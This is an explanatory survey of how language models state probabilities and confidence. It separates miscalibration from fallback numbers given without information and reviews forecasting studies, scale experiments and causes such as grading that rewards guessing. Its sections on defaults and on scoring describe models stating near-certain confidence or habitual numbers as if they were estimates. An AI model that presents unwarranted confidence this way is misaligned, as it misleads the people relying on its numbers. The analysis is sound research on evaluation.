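# Missing knowledge and miscalibration when language models state probabilities

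## Two ways a stated probability can fail

People increasingly ask large language models for probabilities, such as how likely a minister is to resign by March or a drug trial is to succeed. The number a model gives can fail in two ways. The model may have relevant information and still give probabilities that are too high or too low across many questions, which is miscalibration. Or it may have no relevant information and return a habitual number, such as 5% or 50%, that only looks like an estimate. This second failure can be called knowledge-boundary failure, though the literature has not settled on a term for it.

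Distinguishing miscalibration from missing knowledge is useful in practice because someone with a record of past outcomes can correct probabilities that tend to be too low, but the correction can't supply information the model never had.

### How a number comes out of a model

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a study of whether models reason consistently with probabilities, does this with questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark about future events. Its prompt reads, "With what probability is the answer to the following question 'Yes'?" and requires exactly one decimal number between 0 and 1. A stated probability is a number that a model writes out in this way as the chance that something is true or will happen. The model produces it one piece at a time, like any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees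 that the number comes from a calculation.

A researcher can also get a probability from a language model without having it write a number. At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so the researcher can ask a yes-or-no question and read the probability of "yes". *Deal, or no deal (or who knows)?* (2024), a study of predicting how conversations turn out, calls this an implicit forecast and the written number a direct one. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used a version of this method to check answers. They showed a model a question with a proposed answer, offered the options "True" and "False", and read the probability of each. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, divide the probability of "True" by the sum of the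 probabilities of "True" and "False", which excludes any probability the model puts on other words. For example, if the model put 0.6 on "True" and 0.2 on "False", the result would be 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

The probability a model writes may not match its token probabilities. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) lists the written number as "a separate observable channel", and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Studies disagree about which is better. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), one reason is that the result can change with how the researcher measures the comparison, even when the answers stay the same. A finding about token probabilities is therefore weak evidence about the written number,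 which is what users and other software usually see.

A stated probability also differs from stated confidence, a number the model writes out as the chance that its own answer is correct, as in "Thomas Jefferson, 90%". *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) explains why the difference matters. A mathematics problem has no randomness in it, so a perfect system would always answer correctly with confidence 1.0, but a perfect forecaster may still have to say 60% because the event itself is uncertain. In one of the paper's prompts, the model had to give the probability of an event and then, on a scale from 0 to 1, its confidence in that probability. A model might give 5% with confidence 0.9 or 5% with confidence 0.1. In the second case, a reader who sees only the 5% would miss the low confidence, which hints that the model lacks information.

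Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before giving any answer, whether they would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share of correct ones as the target. They distinguish whether a proposed answer is true, which depends on the world, from how likely the model is to know the answer, which depends on the model. Much of the published evidence on numbers that models state out of habit concerns confidence in trivia or exam answers, so applying it to forecasts of events requires an inference that is sometimes weak.

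### Calibration and resolution

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 20% of the events it gives a 20% chance occur. Suppose a model gives 20% to fifty events. If ten of them happen, the model is calibrated at that level. If twenty happen, its estimate is too low, and a systematic gap like this is called miscalibration. Both terms describe sets of forecasts, so the outcome of a single event cannot show whether 5% was the right probability for it.

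Calibration is a weak requirement. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model that always gives 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. But nobody could use its probabilities to pick out its mistakes, because they lack resolution, which is how far the probabilities separate events that happen from events that do not.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, exactly one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because one in 100 is chosen. This forecaster uses the base rate (the share of events of a given kind that happen) as a constant forecast (the same probability for every question). A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of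 the others. This second forecast is more useful, but its measured calibration is worse, because one of the five front-runners (20%) becomes pope and the forecaster gave each of them only 10%.

The informed forecast for the cardinals also has the better Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the constant forecast. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. It reflects both calibration and resolution, and a standard formula separates the two contributions. Some researchers now report resolution separately for language models. *CHAIN* (2026), which presents a forecasting method, groups forecasts by their stated probability and measures how much the frequency of outcomes varies from group to group. A constant forecast produces only one group, so its resolution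 is zero.

Matta and colleagues add that calibration is a property of a forecaster on a particular set of questions. A forecast can be calibrated over a whole set but badly off within part of it. For example, the 1% forecast is calibrated over the whole conclave but far too low for the five front-runners.

### The knowledge boundary

A model's knowledge boundary separates the questions on which it has usable information from those on which it has none. The boundary is hard to draw because a model may answer a question correctly in one wording and fail in another. Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, place a piece of knowledge inside the boundary if the model answers correctly under at least one wording, and outside it otherwise.

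*Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024), a survey, defines three nested boundaries. The narrowest, the outward boundary, contains the knowledge that tests can demonstrate, meaning that the model gives the right answer a probability above some threshold for every wording tested. The next, the parametric boundary, contains all knowledge held in the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that at least one wording, tested or not, would bring out. The widest contains all human knowledge that people can express as a question and an answer. Knowledge between the outward and parametric boundaries is called "prompt-sensitive" because the model has it but some wordings fail to bring it out.

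An evaluator can prove that a model holds a fact by finding one wording that elicits it. A finding that the model lacks the fact is always provisional, however many wordings have failed, because nobody can try them all.

Forecasts strain the definitions further, because the definitions suit facts. A model cannot contain the answer to whether a minister will resign next spring, since nobody has it yet. It can contain evidence, such as who the minister is, how long he has been in the post, and whether his party has turned on him. Because a model may have a fair estimate of how often ministers leave but no information about this one, the boundary seems better treated as gradual for forecasts.

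The boundary of a model's knowledge is fairly predictable in one respect, which is time. A model's training data contain little or nothing about events after its training cutoff, so it has little or no information about them unless someone supplies it. Its knowledge can start to decline before the cutoff. Li and colleagues cite work on Llama 2, which had training data into 2022 but tended to answer with facts from about 2019. They also report that models often remain highly confident on topics where they have little knowledge, which is why the boundary is so hard to see from outside.

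### Four situations behind one "5%"

In a hypothetical example, someone asks four models how likely a certain minister is to leave office within three months, and all four answer 5%.

One model's training data cover the minister well. He has a secure post, a large majority behind him and no scandal. The model gives ministers in this position a 5% chance of leaving and gives those in trouble a higher chance. About five of every hundred ministers it puts at 5% do leave. Its 5% forecast is therefore informed and correct, even if this minister resigns next week.

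Another model has the same information and also distinguishes secure ministers from insecure ones, so its probabilities are informed, but they are miscalibrated because they are too low. Of the ministers it gives a 5% chance of leaving, 10% leave, and of those it gives a 20% chance, 40% leave.

The third model's training data contain nothing about the minister, who took office after the training cutoff in a country the data barely mention. The model still gives 5%, as it would for almost any minister. This is a default value, a number the model returns largely regardless of the question, typically when it lacks information. The knowledge-boundary failure is presenting a default value as an estimate without indicating that information is missing. If the model had added that it had no information about this minister and was relying on how often ministers leave office, the same 5% would have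 been an honest use of a base rate.

The last model does have the decisive fact. Its reasoning includes the minister's announced departure, but it still gives a probability of 5%. This is unexpressed knowledge, meaning information that appears in a model's reasoning or internal activity but is not reflected in the probability it states. It looks the same as missing knowledge to a user, and several research groups report finding it.

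Asking about the opposite outcome sometimes helps show whether a stated probability is an estimate or a default. A model that gives a 5% chance that the minister will leave should give a 95% chance that he will stay. If it gives 5% again, the number can hardly be an estimate. But an answer of 95% is only weak evidence of an estimate, because a model can subtract a default from 100% just as easily.

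Evaluators can also cause default answers. Dai and colleagues' main prompt requires a number under all circumstances and adds, "If for some reason you can't answer, pick the base rate". That is sensible advice for a forecaster, but the resulting numbers don't show which questions the model could not answer. Sometimes the default comes from the software that reads the replies. In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli (2026) found that for one model, GPT-oss-120B, this software had inserted 50 whenever it could not find a confidence value, which accounted for 980 of 1,500 values. Evaluators should therefore check the raw replies before concluding that a model defaults to 50%.

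A stated 50% may be the best possible answer. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a fair coin, for which no extra context or training data would allow a better forecast of heads than 50%. Uncertainty that no available information could remove is called irreducible. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) compares someone who has just been handed a coin and does not know whether it is biased with someone who has tossed it a thousand times and knows its bias well. Both might say 50% for the next toss, but only the first person still has something to learn about the coin's bias.

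Whether uncertainty is irreducible also depends on what information is allowed. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone with the full physical state of a coin could predict the toss better than chance. An evaluator therefore has to define what information counts as available, such as everything public on the day of the question, before judging whether a stated 50% reflects missing knowledge or is the best possible answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend that a model decline to answer when uncertainty is irreducible and look things up when it lacks knowledge. Declining makes sense for an ambiguous question with several valid answers, but not for a coin toss, because 50% is already a complete answer.

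### Where the two failures overlap

A sceptic could say that the two failures are not distinct, because giving a default probability on unfamiliar questions is just another kind of miscalibration. In the data, it often is. In another invented example, 100 ministers hold secure posts and 10 of them leave, while another 100 hold insecure posts and 40 of them leave. The informed model gives the first group a 5% chance of leaving and the second group 20%. The uninformed model gives everyone 5%. Both models' probabilities are far too low overall, so a calibration check will flag both.

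The two failures respond differently to attempts to fix them. Recalibration replaces each stated probability with a corrected one, using a rule fitted on past outcomes. The table uses the best such rule for each model on these 200 cases.

| | Informed, miscalibrated | Default of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Secure posts (10 of 100 leave) | 5% | 5% |
| Shaky posts (40 of 100 leave) | 20% | 5% |
| Brier score | 0.186 | 0.228 |
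| After recalibration | 10% and 40% | 25% for everyone |
| Brier score after recalibration | 0.165 | 0.188 |

After recalibration, both models are perfectly calibrated, but only the informed model's probabilities distinguish ministers at risk of losing office from secure ones. Even before recalibration, the informed model scored about as well as the uninformed model did afterwards. The remaining gap in score will close only if the uninformed model is given information about the ministers.

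A calibration check also cannot detect a default that happens to equal the base rate. In the test set of Dai and colleagues, 83% of the events did not happen. A constant forecast of 17%, which uses no information about any particular event, would have been perfectly calibrated there, with a Brier score of about 0.141. The stated probabilities of Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, were less well calibrated and had a worse Brier score of 0.174, even though they carried some information about individual events. Given one event that happened and one that did not, the model ranked the pair correctly about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple recalibration improved its score to 0.138, slightly better than the constant's, without changing the ranking. The comparison slightly favors the constant, because nobody could have known the 17% in advance.

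A model that does both is the harder case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it makes 100 informed forecasts of 5%, of which 5 come true, and 100 default forecasts of 5%, of which 25 come true. In total, 30 of the 200 events happen, so a recalibration rule based only on the stated number will change every 5% to 15%. The pooled forecasts will then look calibrated, but the informed ones, which were already accurate, will be three times too high, and the defaults will still be too low.

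### Unsettled terms

"Knowledge-boundary failure" is not a standard term. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "boundary failures" loosely for problems a model could avoid by declining to answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stretch "calibration failure" to cover a model that hedges on every response as well as one that is confidently wrong. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses "readout failure" for a signal inside the model that does not reach its written confidence. This is close to unexpressed knowledge.

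The closest alternative to the term "knowledge-boundary failure" is "validity failure", from Cacioli's *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026). The small models in that study gave almost every trivia answer a confidence of 95% or more. Cacioli applied a validity screen borrowed from personality testing and calls the result a validity failure rather than a calibration failure, because no rescaling can recover distinctions the model never wrote down. This argument holds for any constant output. But "validity failure" describes a pattern in the output, while "knowledge-boundary failure" describes a cause, and the pattern can occur without that cause. In the few replies that varied, Cacioli's models tended to give lower confidence on harder questions, so they had some information about the questions. An evaluator can see directly that a model keeps returning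 the same number, but needs further tests to determine whether a lack of information is the reason.

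## The numbers models fall back on, and why

When a model lacks information about a question, it often gives one of a few numbers. For the chance of an event, it usually gives a number near 50% or a low one such as 5%. For confidence in its own answer, it usually gives 90% or more.

### Near 50%

The clearest cases are questions with no content, where the model has nothing to estimate and any number it gives can only be a default. In *Are language models good at making predictions?*, the blogger dynomight (2023) asked GPT-4 for probabilities on 5,000 questions from Manifold, a prediction market where anyone can post a question. A few were users' tests, consisting of little more than "stonk", "test question" or "hmmmm". GPT-4 gave each of these a probability of 0.5.

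In the 24 example forecasts that dynomight printed, 0.5 appears 11 times, and it doesn't always mean the same thing. One question asked whether Litecoin, a cryptocurrency, would close higher on one day than the day before. That is close to a coin toss, so 0.5 was about as good as any forecast could be. Another asked whether the US drug regulator would approve over-the-counter birth control by the end of February 2023. Someone who knew nothing about the application could still have guessed that a regulator probably wouldn't act by any particular early date, and answered well below 50%.

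GPT-4 returned 50% for empty questions, but it was overconfident when it gave other probabilities. Events it rated at about 20% happened 35–40% of the time, and events it rated at 80% happened only 60–75% of the time.

A forecasting tournament from the same year is not further evidence of a 50% default, though it is easy to misread that way. Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered GPT-4 in a three-month contest on the forecasting site Metaculus that drew 843 participants. They analysed the 23 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the Black Sea grain deal would be revived before October. GPT-4's average Brier score was 0.20. A constant forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, because its squared difference from the outcome is 0.25 whether or not the event happens. GPT-4's score was not significantly different from that (p = 0.23), while the human crowd's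 median forecast scored 0.07, much better than the constant forecast.

That result concerns GPT-4's accuracy and does not mean that GPT-4 always answered 50%. Its forecasts were on the correct side of 50% for 16 of the 23 questions. With so few questions, the test was also weak. Given the spread of scores that Schoenegger and Park report, GPT-4's long-run average score could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.28. They suspected that training on human feedback had pulled its forecasts towards 50%, but concluded that their data did not support this. The forecasts were somewhat closer to 50% than the crowd's, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.47).

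The same caution applies to *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), which tested 14 models without letting them look anything up. Most scored around 0.25 or worse. The best, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd. Always answering 50% gives a score of exactly 0.25, so a model that scored worse can't have done that and must have made confident forecasts that turned out wrong.

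Average accuracy has improved a lot since then. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, the combined forecasts of 12 models on 31 questions beat a no-information benchmark and were statistically indistinguishable from those of 925 people. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that by October 2025 GPT-4.5 had reached a Brier score of 0.101 on ForecastBench, still behind the best human forecasters. These averages don't show whether newer models still answer 50% when they know nothing about a question, because a few such answers would barely change an average.

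### A low number

A low default is harder to recognise because most questions about whether something will happen by a certain date resolve to "no", so low numbers are often right. In Dai and colleagues' test set, 83% did, and a constant forecast of 5% would have scored about 0.156. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model that wrote out its reasoning on every question, scored 0.157. When a model repeatedly answers 5% on such questions, an evaluator can't tell from the score whether it was estimating or defaulting to a low number.

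Google's older PaLM 2 tended to give low probabilities on forecasting questions, but other models have tended to give high ones. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* found acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes, which pushes forecasts up. None of the 24 forecasts that dynomight published is below 0.3. Only some models default to low probabilities, and only under some prompts, so an evaluator has to check for this in each case.

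### Near certainty about the model's own answers

The evidence is much stronger for stated confidence. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), which is separate from the forecasting study by Dai and colleagues, tested six models on about 3,100 questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. After each answer, the model had to rate its confidence as a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty").

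Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available numbers. The three most common numbers made up 78–92% of each model's ratings, and a single number often dominated.

| Model | Most common rating | Share of ratings | Accuracy at that rating | Accuracy overall | Distinct numbers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 81% | 21 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 76% | 28 |
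| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 79% | 19 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 72% | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 78% | 17 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 68% | 15 |

Every model was wrong more often than the probability it stated most often implied. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100% confidence in two out of three answers and got about a fifth of those wrong. The table also shows that a model's most common probability barely helped to identify correct answers. Answers given with that probability were only one to four percentage points more likely to be correct than the model's answers overall.

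Dai and Wang also report that Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 79% of the time, counting ties as half. But if the model gave the top rating of 100 as often as they report, and was wrong as often as they report when it did, that figure could not be higher than about 62%. At least one of these numbers must be wrong, so the paper's measures of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers should be read with some caution.

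More than one paper has found this concentration. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence. The model used eight different values in the whole dataset, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95%. They found the same pattern on three other datasets and in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Ratings were even more concentrated in the seven small open models that Cacioli tested on trivia.

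Models state so few different confidence levels that it is hard to choose a suitable cutoff for acting on their answers. On the film reviews, Merdjanovska and colleagues could get 97.9% accuracy by discarding the least confident 23.6% of answers. To reach 98%, they had to move the cutoff to the next value the model used, which meant discarding 39.7%.

When a model often repeats a number near 100, that is weaker evidence of missing knowledge than its answering 50% for "stonk". The models in the table answered most of the questions correctly, so they usually had the information, and high confidence was often deserved. Repeating the number is a knowledge-boundary failure when the model also gives 95 to a question it can't answer. Merdjanovska and colleagues also found some variation beneath the repeated values. When they averaged over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their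 token probabilities, the number of distinct values on the film reviews rose from eight to 630.

### What changing the scale did

If a rating of 95 reflected a considered judgment, the model should give an equivalent number when asked to use another scale. Dai and Wang tested this in three ways.

Dai and Wang first varied how fine the scale was, from 0–5 up to 0–100. Their main measure compares how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones with how well it could do so given its performance on the task. A score of 1 means the confidence separates them as well as it could. The 0–20 scale did best for every model. The gains over 0–100 were statistically significant but modest, from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. The 0–5 scale did worst, presumably because six levels are too few. For GPT-5.2 and LLaMA-4-Maverick, 0–20 kept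 its advantage when replies were sampled more randomly. Still, this is one study, and results based on this measure are among those that need caution.

Then they raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60, so that 60 meant no confidence at all. A model that would have said 70 should now say 88. Instead, the models' ratings clustered closer to the top, and GPT-5.2's score on the same measure fell from 0.92 to 0.69. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's ratings covered just 3.1% of the available range.

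The models' preference for multiples of five is clearest on unusual scales. On a scale from 0 to 73, about one whole number in five is a multiple of five, yet 71–83% of the ratings were. On a scale from 3 to 38, the proportion was still 58–68%. The habit of writing certain numbers sometimes overrode the instruction, and ratings fell well outside the permitted range, as many as 21% of them for Qwen3-30B.

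These experiments all concern confidence in exam-style answers. Neither study covered the probabilities of future events, for which the most common numbers may be different and a scale of 0–20 may not help.

### Prompts that demand a number

The simplest cause of default values is a prompt that leaves no alternative. Dai and colleagues instructed the model to "pick the base rate" if it couldn't answer. The prompt that dynomight used in 2023 has almost the same wording, so the instruction has been in circulation for years. Gentler pressure can have the same effect. Schoenegger and Park told GPT-4 that it was a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record), partly to encourage it to give numbers, and report that this worked reliably.

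Such prompts are certain to produce some defaults, since a model without information still has to write something, but they explain much less about which number it writes. On Dai and colleagues' questions, a model that followed the instruction exactly would have answered about 17%, the base rate. But each prompt contained only one question, so the model could not have seen that rate and would have had to guess it. For "stonk" there is no base rate, and GPT-4 wrote 0.5.

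A direct test would ask a model the same questions twice, first with permission to decline and then without, and check what it writes the second time for the questions it had declined. Neither dynomight nor Dai and colleagues ran this test.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a "can't answer" circuit that is active by default. When the model recognises a familiar name, other activity suppresses the circuit and the model answers. Models might fall back on habitual numbers because a prompt that demands a number overrides this circuit. This is an inference, since the experiments were about declining to answer factual questions and did not test probabilities.

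### Scoring that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace confident errors to the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model tuned to do well on such tests should always guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

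The argument about incentives is sound, and the survey of benchmarks shows that the incentive is widespread. But the paper does not show how much of the behaviour the incentive causes. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different grading.

This explanation also fits some default values better than others. It fits near certainty fairly well, because a test that grades only the answer gives a model no reason to write 60 when it could write 95. It fits event probabilities less well, because the Brier score rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. A forecaster with no information gets the best expected score by giving what it believes is the base rate. Training on Brier scores alone would favour sensible defaults over wild guesses.

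### Round numbers in human text

Models learn from text that people wrote, and people like round numbers. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) notes that numbers ending in 5 are more common than numbers ending in 7 in two large collections of training text. Justinpombrio, a commenter on dynomight's post, pointed out that if people rounded their probabilities to the nearest 10%, a model that had learned to imitate them would round too, however much information it had learned.

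Dai and Wang looked at the token probabilities of two open models just before each wrote its confidence. On the 0–100 scale, multiples of five held more than 92% of the probability among the five most likely tokens. On the 0–20 scale, they held under 70%. Dai and Wang take this as support for the view that the frequency of numbers in training text drives the clustering. The result is consistent with that view, but they did not measure or change the models' training text.

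Imitation explains the rounding well, and it is hard to explain otherwise why models still answer in multiples of five on a scale of 3–38. But imitation does not explain why a model gives the same answer, 95, on half of all questions, because a model could round every estimate to the nearest five and still give 15 to one question and 70 to the next.

### Narrowing by post-training

One possible cause is post-training, the stage after a model has learned from raw text, when developers train it to follow instructions and produce replies that people prefer. This tends to make a model's outputs less varied. Lovering and colleagues gave models short stories in which the chance of each outcome was known, such as someone drawing a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones, and measured the probability of each colour as the next word. GPT-4o gave red a probability of 99.7%, when the right figure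 is about 50%.

Eight open models had both a raw and a post-trained version to compare. The spread of their probabilities was measured in bits, where an even split between two options is one bit and certainty is zero. The post-trained versions' probabilities were less spread out, by an average of 0.50, 0.36 and 1.19 bits on three sets of problems. The comparison is imperfect because the post-trained models also received an instruction that the raw ones did not. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's own measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which agree in direction. GPT-4's token probabilities were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so after it.

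All of this evidence concerns the probabilities that older models assign to the next word or answer option. A model that puts 99.7% on "red" might still write "50%" when asked for the chance of red. Post-training could plausibly have the same effect on written numbers, but this is largely untested. If it does, that would explain why a model settles on one number but not which one, so post-training probably works together with the frequency of round numbers.

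### "Fifty-fifty" in human surveys

People also fall back on particular numbers. When survey respondents can write any percentage they like, their answers usually show a spike at 50. *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, 1999) argues that many of these respondents are using "fifty-fifty" to say that they have no idea, rather than to state a probability of one half. If so, averaging the answers treats expressions of ignorance as probability estimates.

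The US Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, asks a follow-up question when respondents give a 50% chance of living to a certain age. The interviewer asks whether they think living and dying are about equally likely or whether they are just unsure. Many say they are unsure, which the 50% answer alone would not have shown.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found a more general version of the habit. People asked to divide probability among listed options seem to start from an equal split and adjust too little. They start at 50% each with two options and 25% each with four, so splitting one option into several raises the total probability they give it. The bias shrank as people knew more about the subject, as one would expect if they rely on the equal split when they know little. Leading decision analysts also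 showed the bias, despite their expertise in probability.

The comparison is useful for designing tests, but it doesn't show that models and people share a mechanism. People can usually refuse to answer, which a model required to give a number cannot do. Models without information also do not reliably split probability evenly across the possible outcomes. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) asked models for the probabilities in 80 published networks of related events, such as the chance that a smoker has lung cancer. In one control condition, they swapped the variable names at random, so a question might concern the chance of some construction time given lung cancer. In another, they removed the explanations of the variables. In both conditions, an even split was closer to the true probabilities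 than the models' answers were.

With the correct names and explanations, most models beat the equal split, so their numbers were informative. The models lacked a sensible fallback for when that information was missing.

### Is a fallback a failure at all?

Much of this behaviour is arguably reasonable. For someone who knows nothing about a particular minister, the base rate is the right answer, so it makes sense to repeat it for the next unfamiliar minister.

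The mathematics supports the objection. If a share *b* of events happen and a forecaster gives the constant *c* to all of them, the expected Brier score is

*b*(1 − *b*) + (*c* − *b*)².

The first part is unavoidable for anyone who can't tell the events apart. The second is the penalty for choosing the wrong constant, and it disappears when the constant equals the base rate. Answering 50% guarantees a score of 0.25 whatever happens, which protects a forecaster who doesn't know whether the base rate is high or low.

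The default probabilities that models give often miss the relevant base rate. On Dai and colleagues' questions, always answering 50% would have given a Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.141 for always answering the true base rate of 17% (lower is better). A forecaster could do better than 50% without knowing anything about the individual events, just by knowing that most proposed events do not happen by their deadline. In Nafar and colleagues' control conditions, the models did worse than an even split, which requires no knowledge.

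Of the numbers models fall back on, those near 100% are the hardest to justify. If a model has only its average accuracy to go on, it should state that as its confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average accuracy on Dai and Wang's questions was 78%, but it repeatedly stated 100%.

There is rarely a single relevant base rate. The minister belongs to the group of all ministers, of ministers in that country, and of ministers in their first months in office, and the rate of leaving office differs between these groups. An evaluator should therefore not call a default wrong for being slightly off from one of those rates. But this doesn't justify a default of 50% for events that are rare under any grouping.

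Even when a fallback number is well chosen, the reader can't tell that it is a fallback. Suppose an analyst has time to investigate ten of a hundred ministers, and a model gives each of the hundred a 5% chance of leaving. If the model has examined each case, there is little reason to choose one minister over another. If it recognised only sixty of the names, the analyst's time would be best spent on the other forty, but the analyst can't tell from the numbers which forty they are. Adding a sentence to say that a figure is a general rate would fix this without changing the forecast.

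Dai and colleagues had models state their confidence in their own forecasts, and the forecasts that the models rated as more certain were not, in general, more accurate. A second number like this is easier to collect and resembles the follow-up question in the Health and Retirement Study, but here it was a noisy guide to the size of the errors.

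## Low probabilities when most events do not happen

A model's tendency to default to low probabilities is hard to notice because most forecasting questions resolve "no". A question has to name a specific event and a deadline, and *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) points out that the more specific the condition, the less likely it is to come true in time.

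The score of a constant 5% forecast depends on how often the events happen. If a share *b* of them happen, the forecast scores 0.0025 + 0.9*b* by the earlier formula for constant forecasts, while the best constant forecast scores *b*(1 − *b*).

| Share of events that happen | Always 5% | Best constant | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.250 |
| 10% | 0.093 | 0.090 | 0.250 |
| 17% | 0.156 | 0.141 | 0.250 |
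| 25% | 0.228 | 0.188 | 0.250 |
| 40% | 0.363 | 0.240 | 0.250 |

When one event in ten happens, a model that always answers 5% scores almost as well as one that always gives the best constant answer. When one in four happens, the model that always answers 5% scores only slightly better than one that always answers 50%. An evaluator therefore needs to know the share of "yes" outcomes before interpreting a score.

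Knowledge about rare events also has little effect on an average score. Paleka and colleagues, who gave the example of the conclave, imagine 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses scores about 0.125, where lower is better. A forecaster who knows only the base rate of the rare events, but improves the score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, scores about 0.10 and looks better. Perfect knowledge of the rare events improves the score on them by less than 0.05 compared with always predicting 5%.

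### PaLM 2 and the Google prediction market

Pratt and colleagues encountered this problem with PaLM 2, a Google model that is several generations old. They compared its probabilities with those from GleanGen, an internal market where more than 2,000 Google employees traded a virtual currency on whether events would happen. They dropped questions about Google and kept those on Covid-19, finance, the technology industry and miscellaneous topics. PaLM 2's training data ended in July 2022, so they used the market's probabilities from 1 August 2022, when 78 questions in their main set were open. Both sets of probabilities were therefore based on roughly the same information.

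In the plain prompt, the researchers gave the model the event, the exact condition, the deadline, the number of days left and some background, and asked for a prediction between 0 and 100%. They averaged eight answers to each question. They also tried six more elaborate methods, most of them borrowed from good human forecasters. They told the model it was a superforecaster, or had it break the event into steps, start from a base rate, argue both sides, take on the role of an expert, or read news headlines first.

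| | All questions | Events that happened | Events that did not | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human market | 0.1334 | 0.2592 | 0.0901 | 0.1746 |
| Plain prompt | 0.1221 | 0.3407 | 0.0503 | 0.1955 |
| Superforecaster role | 0.1483 | 0.3334 | 0.0860 | 0.2097 |
| Steps | 0.1895 | 0.2378 | 0.1728 | 0.2053 |
| Base rate first | 0.1562 | 0.4545 | 0.0534 | 0.2540 |
| Both sides | 0.1553 | 0.3406 | 0.0914 | 0.2159 |
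| Expert roles | 0.1706 | 0.2176 | 0.1544 | 0.1860 |
| News headlines | 0.1235 | 0.3353 | 0.0546 | 0.1950 |

PaLM 2 beat the market with a plain prompt, and none of the elaborate methods did better. Pratt and colleagues doubted that this showed forecasting skill. They concluded that the model tended to give low probabilities, which scored well because most of the events did not happen.

They offered three pieces of evidence. The model scored far worse on events that happened than on events that did not, and this gap was larger than the market's. Asking for a rationale before the number consistently raised the probabilities, which they thought explained why the elaborate methods scored worse. They also reversed the questions, changing "Candidate A becomes president" to "Candidate A does not become president". The model's average probability was 25.3% for the original events and 60.4% for the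 reversed ones, which add up to about 86% instead of 100%.

### Was it only a low lean?

The scores in the table also reveal how many of the 78 events happened, because the overall score is an average of the two separate scores, weighted by the number of events in each group. The answer is 19 or 20, about a quarter. (In the full set of 351 questions, 140 resolved "yes", or 40%. An early "yes" closes a question, which may be part of the reason that those still open on a given day lean further towards "no".)

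A quarter of the events happened, so the best constant forecast would have scored about 0.19, and always answering 5% would have scored about 0.23. PaLM 2 scored 0.122, so giving low probabilities cannot by itself explain its result.

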